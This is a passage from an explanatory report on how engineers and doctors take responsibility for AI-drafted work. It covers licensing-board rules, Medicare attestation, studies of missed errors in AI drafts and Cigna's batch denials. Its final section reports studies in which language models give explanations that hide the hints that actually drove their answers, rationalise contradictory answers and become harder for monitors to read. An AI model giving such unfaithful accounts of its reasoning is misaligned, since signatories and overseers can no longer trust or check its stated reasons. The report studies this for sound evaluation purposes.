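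The board was less consistent on disclosure. It argued that AI had shaped the work so fundamentally that A should have acknowledged it under the society's rule on giving credit. But it formally concluded that A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

### What boards now require when AI did the work

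The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors makes the clearest demand for reworking in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). An engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee all its input data and be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. She may give it only data she has verified as accurate and complete. She must be involved while the work is in progress, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how she validated them.

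"Capable of reproducing" could mean that an engineer has the skill, even if the work would take her three months, or that she also has the data, software and time to do it on this project. The guidelines don't require her to reproduce the output every time, but if she never does, neither she nor the board has much evidence that she could. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by the board's assistant executive director, states that engineers bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge and that their work must be reproducible without AI.

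NCEES adopted a milder national text, Position Statement 6.10, in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces it in full. Under the statement, engineers must critically assess AI outputs and confirm their accuracy with independent checks before using them. The results should be verifiable, and the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them should be clearly documented. An independent check can be much smaller than a reproduction, and the statement doesn't specify how much of the output the check must cover. The statement also isn't binding by itself. The Idaho board sent it to engineers for their consideration in January 2026 and noted that the state had not adopted it as law or rule.

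Texas asks less of engineers than North Carolina does. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers should check that the AI's outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with generally accepted engineering principles, and should not use it on projects outside their competence. The board considered its existing rules adequate and did not ask for independent reproduction. But engineers can't tell whether an analysis is complete without some idea of what it should contain. A conscientious engineer in Texas might therefore do much the same work as one in North Carolina, though the Texas rules make it easier for a hurried engineer to claim compliance.

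Newer guidance elsewhere calls for more checking. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the professional regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. It calls for closer professional oversight and independent review of the outputs when nobody can inspect a tool's internal logic, as with most tools based on language models. Engineers must verify AI-generated designs and calculations "using traditional methods or professional judgment". The "or" weakens this requirement, because an engineer could claim to have used her judgment without leaving any trace of it. But the guideline also requires auditable records of the validation steps, which a committee will examine if someone complains.

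NCEES has meanwhile been more concerned with forged seals. Its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), prepared for its August 2026 meeting, describes a rise in fraudulent seals on work bought through freelance websites. The committee that reviewed the sealing rule recommended no changes until the profession settles on additional security measures, while another committee proposed clearer wording on digital seals and signatures. One idea under discussion was to authenticate seals electronically, as banks do with transactions. Electronic authentication would help prove who sealed a document, but not whether that engineer had judged the work in it.

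### What redoing the work costs

How much time an agent saves an engineer who must rework what it does depends on which part of the job it takes over. Suppose a permit analysis takes ten hours by hand, with six spent finding documents, entering the bridge's dimensions and writing up the result, and four spent interpreting the inspection findings, choosing assumptions and judging the outcome. The Florida and NCEES rules excuse a successor engineer from redrawing, and by analogy the agent could take over most of the six hours. The engineer would still spend the other four, but could handle up to two and a half times as many permits as before. Even so, a manager who has seen the agent finish in minutes may regard those four hours as a delay.

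She can reproduce some results with a much simpler method than the agent used. Suppose the truck's weight on one 20-metre span is 2,000 kilonewtons (about 200 tonnes), spread evenly over the middle 15 metres. The span rests freely on a support at each end. Engineers measure how strongly a load bends such a span by its bending moment, which is greatest at the middle:

M = W(2L − a) / 8 = 2,000 × (40 − 15) / 8 = 6,250 kilonewton-metres

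Here W is the load, L is the length of the span and a is the length the load is spread over. If the agent's detailed model gives 3,100 for the truck, she knows that either she or the agent has made a mistake, or that the agent's figure covers only part of the bridge's width. She can do this check in a minute without AI.

This formula gives the bending for the full width of the bridge. It doesn't give each girder's share, which depends on where the truck drives and what else is on the bridge, or the strength left in the steel. The agent's recommendation could mislead her on these two points, so she should spend most of her four hours examining them. A quick check of the arithmetic frees time for that work but would be a poor substitute for it.

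The engineer's work is harder to limit when an agent has picked one design from ten thousand, because no engineer could repeat the search by hand. She could still calculate whether the chosen design meets the code, and seal it as adequate without vouching that it is the cheapest or the best. Whether this meets North Carolina's requirement depends on whether "the output" includes the agent's finding that no other candidate was better. She can reproduce the design and its supporting calculations but not that finding, so the document she seals should not contain it.

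### Partial seals

An engineer who can't rework everything might prefer to seal only the part she has judged. The *Model Rules* allow two or more engineers to seal the same document if a note under each seal states the subject matter that engineer is responsible for. According to NSPE, the profession's ethics code also allows one engineer to seal a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed it.

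Engineers can also divide responsibility between old and new work. According to a summary from the American Council of Engineering Companies, a successor in North Carolina who revises an unavailable engineer's sealed document may take responsibility for all of it or only for the revisions. If she takes responsibility only for the revisions, she identifies, signs, seals and dates them, often with a disclaimer that she certifies nothing else. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code (2025), plans from another state can keep their original engineer's seal, and a Wisconsin professional attaches a separate sealed certificate.

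All these arrangements divide the work among licensed people, and an agent has no licence. The Texas rule, as Decatur Professional Development (2026) reproduces it, requires that when several engineers work on a document, all the engineering be clearly attributable to whoever is responsible for it. If the bridge engineer sealed the traffic assumptions but not the agent's structural analysis, nobody would be responsible for the analysis. Her partial seal would accurately show what she had judged, but the department would still lack the complete, sealed analysis it needs.

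Partial seals could help if a second engineer sealed the remaining parts. A transport department might have one specialist test the agent's structural method thoroughly, check its result for each permit and seal that part. The permit engineer would then seal the decisions specific to the crossing, such as whether the inspection is recent enough. North Carolina treats standard designs similarly, making a successor engineer responsible for adapting the design to the site and for its compliance with the code.

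When engineers divide the work, each can also assume that the other has checked something, as happened with the Hyatt Regency's connections. The structural specialist might treat the closed lane as a given, and the permit engineer might mistake it for a technical setting in the analysis. To prevent this, the note under one of their seals should name the lane closure.

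## What doctors must do before signing a draft

In US teaching hospitals, senior doctors, called teaching or attending physicians, sign for the work of residents every day. Residents are qualified doctors training in a specialty, and they examine patients, write notes and read scans. AI systems now draft some of the same documents, and researchers have planted errors in these drafts to test whether doctors notice, so there is experimental evidence from medicine as well as rules.

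### Signing for a trainee's work

The main US rule is a condition of payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Under the eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, Medicare generally pays a teaching physician's fee for work a resident took part in only if the physician was present during the "key portion". A surgeon must be present for all critical parts of an operation and immediately available for the rest, but she can leave opening and closing to the resident. In an endoscopy, the physician must be present for the entire viewing. In an ordinary hospital consultation, she must be present for the part that determines how much she bills. The rule doesn't settle whether the diagnosis was right or who is liable for it.

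The patient's record must also show that the teaching physician was involved, usually through a short statement called an attestation. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, requires the notes to identify the service, the teaching physician's part in it and whether she was physically present. The University of Virginia's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024) recommends that a surgeon write, "I was present for the entire procedure. I have edited this report as appropriate."

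According to The Hospitalist, Medicare rejects notes such as "Seen and agree" or "Discussed with resident. Agree", as well as a countersignature alone. These show that the senior doctor agreed, but not whether she examined the patient or had any part in the plan.

An attestation can become a formula too, since doctors may insert one with a macro, a command that produces preset text. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ* states that the resident's and teaching physician's entries only have to support the bill when taken together, so the resident's note can supply most of the detail about the patient. Medicare's claims manual does not accept records in which both doctors used only macros. That rule made sense when only a person could write details about a particular patient. If an AI system drafts the resident's note, the record can be full of such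 details even though neither doctor has thought about them.

An exception in the regulation for certain outpatient clinics comes closer to requiring adoption. Residents with more than six months' training may handle simpler visits there without the teaching physician in the room. She may direct no more than four residents at a time and can have no other duties. During or immediately after each visit, she must go over the patient's history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatments with the resident. She can then ask what he didn't examine and why he ruled something out. She could ask an agent the same questions, but its answers might not match what it had done.

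The rule for medical students is stricter. SIU School of Medicine (2023) quotes the requirement that the teaching physician personally perform or re-perform the physical examination and the medical decision making, though she may verify the student's notes instead of rewriting them. Florida similarly requires an engineer who adopts old plans to redo the thinking but not the drawings. A resident is a doctor and can answer for some of his own work, but a student can't, and an agent is more like the student in that respect.

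### Reviewing a resident's scan report

In radiology, the resident often writes a preliminary report, which the attending radiologist corrects, adds to or clarifies before signing. Federal regulations don't generally require the attending to be present while the resident reads the scan. Medicare pays for the interpretation if a physician other than a resident performed or reviewed it. But under Medicare's claims manual, the attending should state that she personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and Medicare doesn't pay if she only countersigned.

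The radiologist must look at the image herself, so she may find a shadow that the resident left out of his report. The bridge engineer could check the evidence in the same way by opening the inspection report instead of relying on the agent's sentence about it.

Radiologists have little time to look at each case. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a 2026 study, reports that senior radiologists in major Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The study also cites evidence that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences.

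An AI draft needs this review even if it is better than a resident's. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a 2026 study of emergency patients, compared five systems with radiologists. Reviewers had clinically significant disagreements with 13.3% of residents' reports and 5.6% of those from the best system, AIRead. That is about one AIRead report in eighteen, which is too many for a radiologist to sign them without review. AIRead invented findings in 0.3% of its reports, but the other four systems did so in 5.4% to 17.4% of theirs, so a hospital would need evidence about the system it uses.

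### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it qualifies for an exemption Congress created in 2016. One of the exemption's four conditions is that the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient. The other three require that the software not analyse medical images or signals, that it work from medical information such as test results and guidelines, and that it support a professional's decision rather than replace it.

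The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, describes how software can meet the condition on independent review. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users, the intended patients and the input the software needs. It should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developers relied on and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The output should give relevant details about the particular patient and point out any missing or unexpected input.

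In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for a patient whose kidneys have failed. It names the practice guidelines it uses, describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor could check that match herself. The FDA also advises developers to put the information most important to the decision first and make further detail available, because too much information would hinder the doctor.

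This is a useful specification for an agent's designer, and its item on missing information would have alerted the bridge engineer to the unconfirmed lane closure. But it tests only the software, which meets the condition even if the doctor never opens the explanation. The FDA mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to test whether the stated basis produced the recommendation. That omission matters more for a language model, which can cite the right guideline after reaching its answer in some other way, than for software that follows a published guideline step by step.

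Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the FDA considers a doctor unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects time pressure to increase automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. An article in the National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings.

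If software fails the condition, the FDA regulates it as a device, and the developer may have to show that it is safe and effective. Developers can thus roughly choose between offering reasons and certifying performance. Congress has removed that choice for software that reads images, so a program that drafts a report from an X-ray is a device however well its output is explained. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that summarises findings a radiologist has already made and adds a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, if the program otherwise meets the conditions, only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text.

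### Whether doctors notice errors in a draft

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

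The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error in four faulty drafts. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore shows that a doctor read some of the draft, but not that she judged its medical content.

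Only five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, so nothing in it would have looked wrong to someone who had accepted its diagnosis. To catch the mistake, a doctor had to use the patient's message to work out what might be wrong, then compare her conclusion with the draft.

The simulation was small and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis unaided. The doctors may also have been less careful than usual because no real patients were at risk, though they may be more hurried at work.

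Doctors turn down many AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, describes a near-universal need for edits before sending. The drafts were generally longer than doctors' own messages, so some of this editing may be about length. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context. Low use protects patients from some bad drafts, but a hospital can't infer much from it about how carefully doctors checked the drafts they sent.

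### Drafts that saved time without losing quality

Radiology studies have had better results. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, asked one certified radiologist and two residents to report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half the reports from a simulated AI draft and half from a standard template that described a normal chest. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The drafts cut the median reporting time by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant.

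Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. These counts are too small to rule out that the planted errors did harm. The study also compared the drafts with a template describing a normal chest, rather than with a blank page. The template is itself a draft, and it is wrong wherever the patient has an abnormality. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a company that makes AI for radiology.

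*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt et al., 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists in a 12-hospital system wrote from AI drafts during real clinical work with the same number from before those radiologists began using drafts. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written from drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

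The radiologists in this study edited the drafts heavily, making about 31 word changes for every 100 words of draft in a typical chest report and about 63 in reports on other body parts. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes over the period could have affected the times. The finished reports were about as good as before, but nobody planted errors in the drafts, so the study doesn't show how many of the drafts' mistakes the radiologists caught.

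*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in China in which two junior radiologists reported separately on each of 296 patients, one with an AI draft and one without. Those with a draft were 18.3% faster, and expert evaluators gave their reports a higher average quality score, 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. For reports that began with an AI draft, this put another step between the signatory and the agent, because the senior radiologist was reviewing a junior colleague's review of the draft. The scores are for the junior radiologists' reports, so they don't measure how carefully the senior radiologists examined them.

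These results are more encouraging than those from the simulation with patients' messages, but the studies measured different things. Biro and colleagues counted how many known errors got through, while the radiology studies mostly assessed finished reports, including those that began with a good draft. The radiologists also had to look at an image to do their job, whereas a doctor answering messages can send a plausible reply without checking the patient's record.

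A doctor can sign an accurate report without being able to defend it. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes an experiment in which eight readers, half of them novices, interpreted 35 chest X-rays. AI-assisted structured reports brought the novices up to the accuracy of the more experienced readers. Patients would benefit from that, but a novice who depended on the software might struggle to explain a finding without it.

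Well-written reasons can make errors harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of people reading images with a language model's help. Higher-quality rationales lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer incorrect suggestions.

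Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. In a trial published in *NEJM AI*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. The doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies and may have missed others. They were well placed to check the drafts because they had been in the room, like a teaching physician who was present for the key portion. Someone signing an agent's analysis has no memory of the work to check it against.

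### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

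One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 10,000 hours. These signatures fit even Lumbroso's strict definition of a rubber stamp, because a doctor who never opened the file would have signed whatever was in it.

The same director's signature was on a letter telling Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, that a $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. The test had shown a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records contained no earlier diagnosis of a deficiency, which he could hardly have had without a test. An outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second letter gave a bad reason even though it was specific to his case, so an insurer can't prove that a doctor exercised judgment just by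 including such a reason.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. That is true of the treatment under review, but patients who have to pay for one test may hesitate to have another.

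Paying claims automatically is much easier to justify than refusing them automatically. If the program pays a claim by mistake, the insurer bears the loss, but a mistaken refusal leaves the patient with the bill and good reason to ask why. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argued that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more doctors. That might justify letting a well-tested rule decide and telling patients so, if the law allowed it, but it doesn't justify having a doctor sign a judgment that no doctor made.

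Several states have since passed laws on such reviews. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and AI tools are barred from doing so. An Arizona law that took effect in 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

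Arizona's wording addresses bulk signing more directly than California's, since a named professional can formally make a decision without reading anything. But many states already required a doctor's review while Cigna's doctors were signing in batches. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with existing state law. The effect of the new laws will therefore depend on whether regulators check how doctors carry out the reviews, for instance by asking how long they spent on each file.

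### Four levels of adoption

A signature alone isn't enough in medicine or engineering, but the two fields look for different evidence behind it. Engineering boards ask whether the engineer controlled the work, and Florida and North Carolina expect her to be able to redo it. Medicare asks whether the doctor was there or looked at the scan herself. The rules differ partly because an engineer can rerun a calculation years later, while a doctor who wasn't at an examination can't recreate it from the notes, since the patient may have changed.

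Together, the rules suggest a four-level scale for how far a signatory has made an agent's reasons her own. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | What it requires | Closest existing rule | Decisions that warrant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Could inspect | She can get at the reasons, understand them and has time to review them | The FDA's condition on independent review | Cheap, reversible decisions that nobody is likely to question, such as paying a routine claim |
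| 2. Has inspected | She has compared the reasons with the evidence and agrees | The attending radiologist's review of a scan report | Frequent decisions whose errors are visible in the draft or its sources, such as a reply about clinic opening hours |
| 3. Can defend | She can answer questions and objections without the agent | The review with the resident in an outpatient clinic | Decisions that single out a person who could ask why, such as refusing a claim or recommending surgery |
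| 4. Can reproduce | She could reach the conclusion herself without the agent | Re-performing a student's examination, and the Florida and North Carolina engineering rules | Dangerous or irreversible decisions in which the draft may omit something vital and no other qualified person answers for the work |

At level 1, the signatory has the opportunity to check the draft but may not use it. At level 2, she has checked it but may have agreed too easily, as a doctor might after comparing a draft's advice about stomach viruses with a textbook. Asking her what ruled out ketoacidosis would show whether she had reached level 3, where adoption begins. Level 4 requires her to make the diagnosis herself, so she has to consider what the draft left out. This matters when people might not think to ask a question like the one about ketoacidosis.

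By this scale, Medicare's rule for scans requires too little. The attending radiologist has to inspect the image, but a surgeon about to operate could reasonably ask her to defend her findings. In practice, a trained radiologist who has looked properly can usually do so. A less experienced signatory may not be able to, so two people can do the same review and reach different levels on the scale.

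Urgent decisions don't fit the scale well, because a doctor may have only seconds to act on an alarm, which is too little time to reach even level 2. In those cases, the hospital should use a system with strong evidence behind it and record that the doctor relied on it. If a doctor has plenty of time but still can't reach the level a decision warrants, she should get help from someone who can, or sign only for what she has judged.

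Different parts of a single decision can also need different levels. For the transformer, the engineer should be at level 4 on the condition of the steel and the traffic assumption, but level 1 is enough for the structural program's arithmetic.

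## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

A teaching physician who asks a resident what ruled out a diagnosis can expect the answer to bear some relation to what the resident thought at the time. An agent asked the same question generates more text, which may have as little to do with its recommendation as its first explanation did. Researchers therefore test explanations against behaviour, usually by changing something in the case and running the model again.

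### The hint test

The most common test uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours (C). They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably influenced the answer there, and count how many of the explanations mention the hint.

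Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions, 60 answers change to the one hinted at, and 21 of those 60 explanations mention the hint. The faithfulness score is 21/60, or 35%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint didn't change those answers, so there was no influence to report. With only 60 cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

Some of the 60 answers would have moved without the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint omits nothing. Researchers estimate the number of such cases by counting moves to options that nobody hinted at. Suppose each question has four options, and 20 answers moved to one of the two that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is 10 per option, so about 10 of the 60 moves to the hinted option were probably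 chance too. Removing them raises the score to 21/50, or 42%. The correction assumes that chance moves spread evenly across the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct, because a model that retries a question is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

The score also depends on what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 explanations gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An explanation can also mention the professor but present the answer as the model's own work, which hardly acknowledges the professor's influence.

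A high score covers only the planted hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out that many other factors could affect a model's reasoning. A bridge agent might mention every professor and still follow an old permit without disclosing it. The transport department would have to test for that by running the same cases with and without the permit in the file.

A low score is also open to dispute. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When its researchers allowed more attempts at each question, explanations that mentioned a professor's hint appeared much more often, though this hardly happened with some other hints. They infer that the hint shaped the reasoning every time, even when the explanation left it out. This distinction hardly helps a signatory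 who receives one justification. A hint that changed the answer is not one of the minor considerations that Baum and colleagues allow an explanation to omit.

### Other tests

Three other kinds of test look for influences in different places.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reasoning | Cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake or reword it | Whether the answer depends on the written steps | Whether the steps leave something out |
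| Swapped attribute | Change a detail such as a patient's age or an applicant's postcode | Whether that detail affects the answer, whatever the explanation mentions | Why it has an effect, or whether some other detail does |
| Internal probing | Train a simple classifier to find information in the model's internal activity | Whether the information is present inside the model | Whether the model used it, unless researchers also alter the activity |

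If an agent's reasoning has ten steps and deleting the last seven never changes the answer, those seven steps didn't produce it. This may be harmless, since a capable model may not need to write out an easy sum. Rewording the reasoning can reveal a rarer problem. If performance drops when researchers change the words but keep the meaning, the original wording carried information that a human reader couldn't see.

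*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes this hidden code from two other failures. A model may give reasons for an answer it had already settled on, or it may need to write text that does not reflect the computation it is doing at the time. The paper recommends a set of tests because no single test catches all three failures.

For an organisation buying an agent, swapping attributes is the most practical test, because the buyer only needs to change the input and read the output. The changed case still has to make sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises an earlier method that produced medically inconsistent cancer patients, whom a model might treat differently for good reason. The organisation should also run the unchanged case several times, or it may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the swap.

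### Results from 2023 to 2025

Two studies from 2023 established most of these methods. Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reports that this feature affected the answers but none of the explanations mentioned it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, and found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

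*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that when Lanham's group compared models of different sizes, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones. The largest models may have needed the written steps less, so this result is not a reason for a company to buy the medium-sized model for its honesty.

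The models in those studies are now old. In 2025, Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a signatory shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

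Planted hints are artificial, and models might behave better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,400 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. Each model answered each question ten times, and a pair counted as unfaithful only if the contradiction was frequent and fitted a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. In a 2025 version of the paper, the rate of unfaithful pairs was 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning allowance.

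The explanations for the contradictory answers often looked sound on their own. A model would give a film two different release dates to support the same answer both times. Or it would change the standard, measuring only the city proper to argue that a city was smaller and a wider area to argue that it was larger. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, in which case the facts did lead to the answer. But they could detect part of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that the answer often came first.

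Meanwhile, many researchers were treating the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical AI papers, 16 did so.

### Measurements in 2026

Young ran the hint test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that had influenced them. A model's maker and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

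Those scores include acknowledgements in the chain of thought, which a signatory seldom sees. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in the first paper, the figure was 92.5%, so someone who read only its answers would have missed nearly all the acknowledgements behind its high score.

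Keyword searches are crude, and this one may overstate the gap because its list included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. But chance matches can't easily explain the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where 93% of the chains of thought contained a keyword and none of the 819 answers did.

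*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used real records instead of hints. Its researchers gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Five models, including some of the 18, then predicted how each of the 18 would judge a similar profile, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

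gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so each model's explanations helped on average.

Explanations from a different model worked nearly as well as those from the model that made the decision. When the researchers substituted an explanation by another company's model that had given the same answer, the score for Claude 4.5 models fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%. No family of models lost more than 4.3 points. The researchers reasonably take the difference as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But an outsider's plausible guess provided most of the benefit, so the case that the stated reasons drove the decision is weaker than it would appear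 from the scores alone.

Between about 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A person who read only the first answer could have adopted the principle and defended it well without suspecting that it hadn't determined the model's choice.

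In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations became more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so they did not usually hide prejudice. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed relevant facts. Explanations were least useful for the moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. This is a problem for signatories whose decisions involve values. The tests used short profiles with two possible answers, and an agent that works through a hundred documents may do better or worse.

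Developers now publish some of their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Davies and Bearman reviewed the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's scores showed that unfaithful reasoning persisted but was becoming less common in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness, but called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

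OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability, which is how well an observer, here another AI model, can work out what a model did from the text it produced. Monitors that read the chain of thought generally did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because GPT-6 Astra wrote less of it and sometimes almost none. In a test that planted a patient's opinion in health questions, the opinion shifted the model's answers while its chain of thought gave "an independent-looking rationale". Yet its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's had, the opposite of the gap Young found. A hospital can't infer the faithfulness of the final text from a score for the chain of thought, so it should test the text its doctors will read.

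### METR's defence of imperfect reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that strict faithfulness is too much to ask. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a METR paper, describes the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work a model can't do in one go. A model can use a hint like "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down. But if the hint is itself a puzzle, the model needs the scratchpad to solve it, and the working should be visible there.

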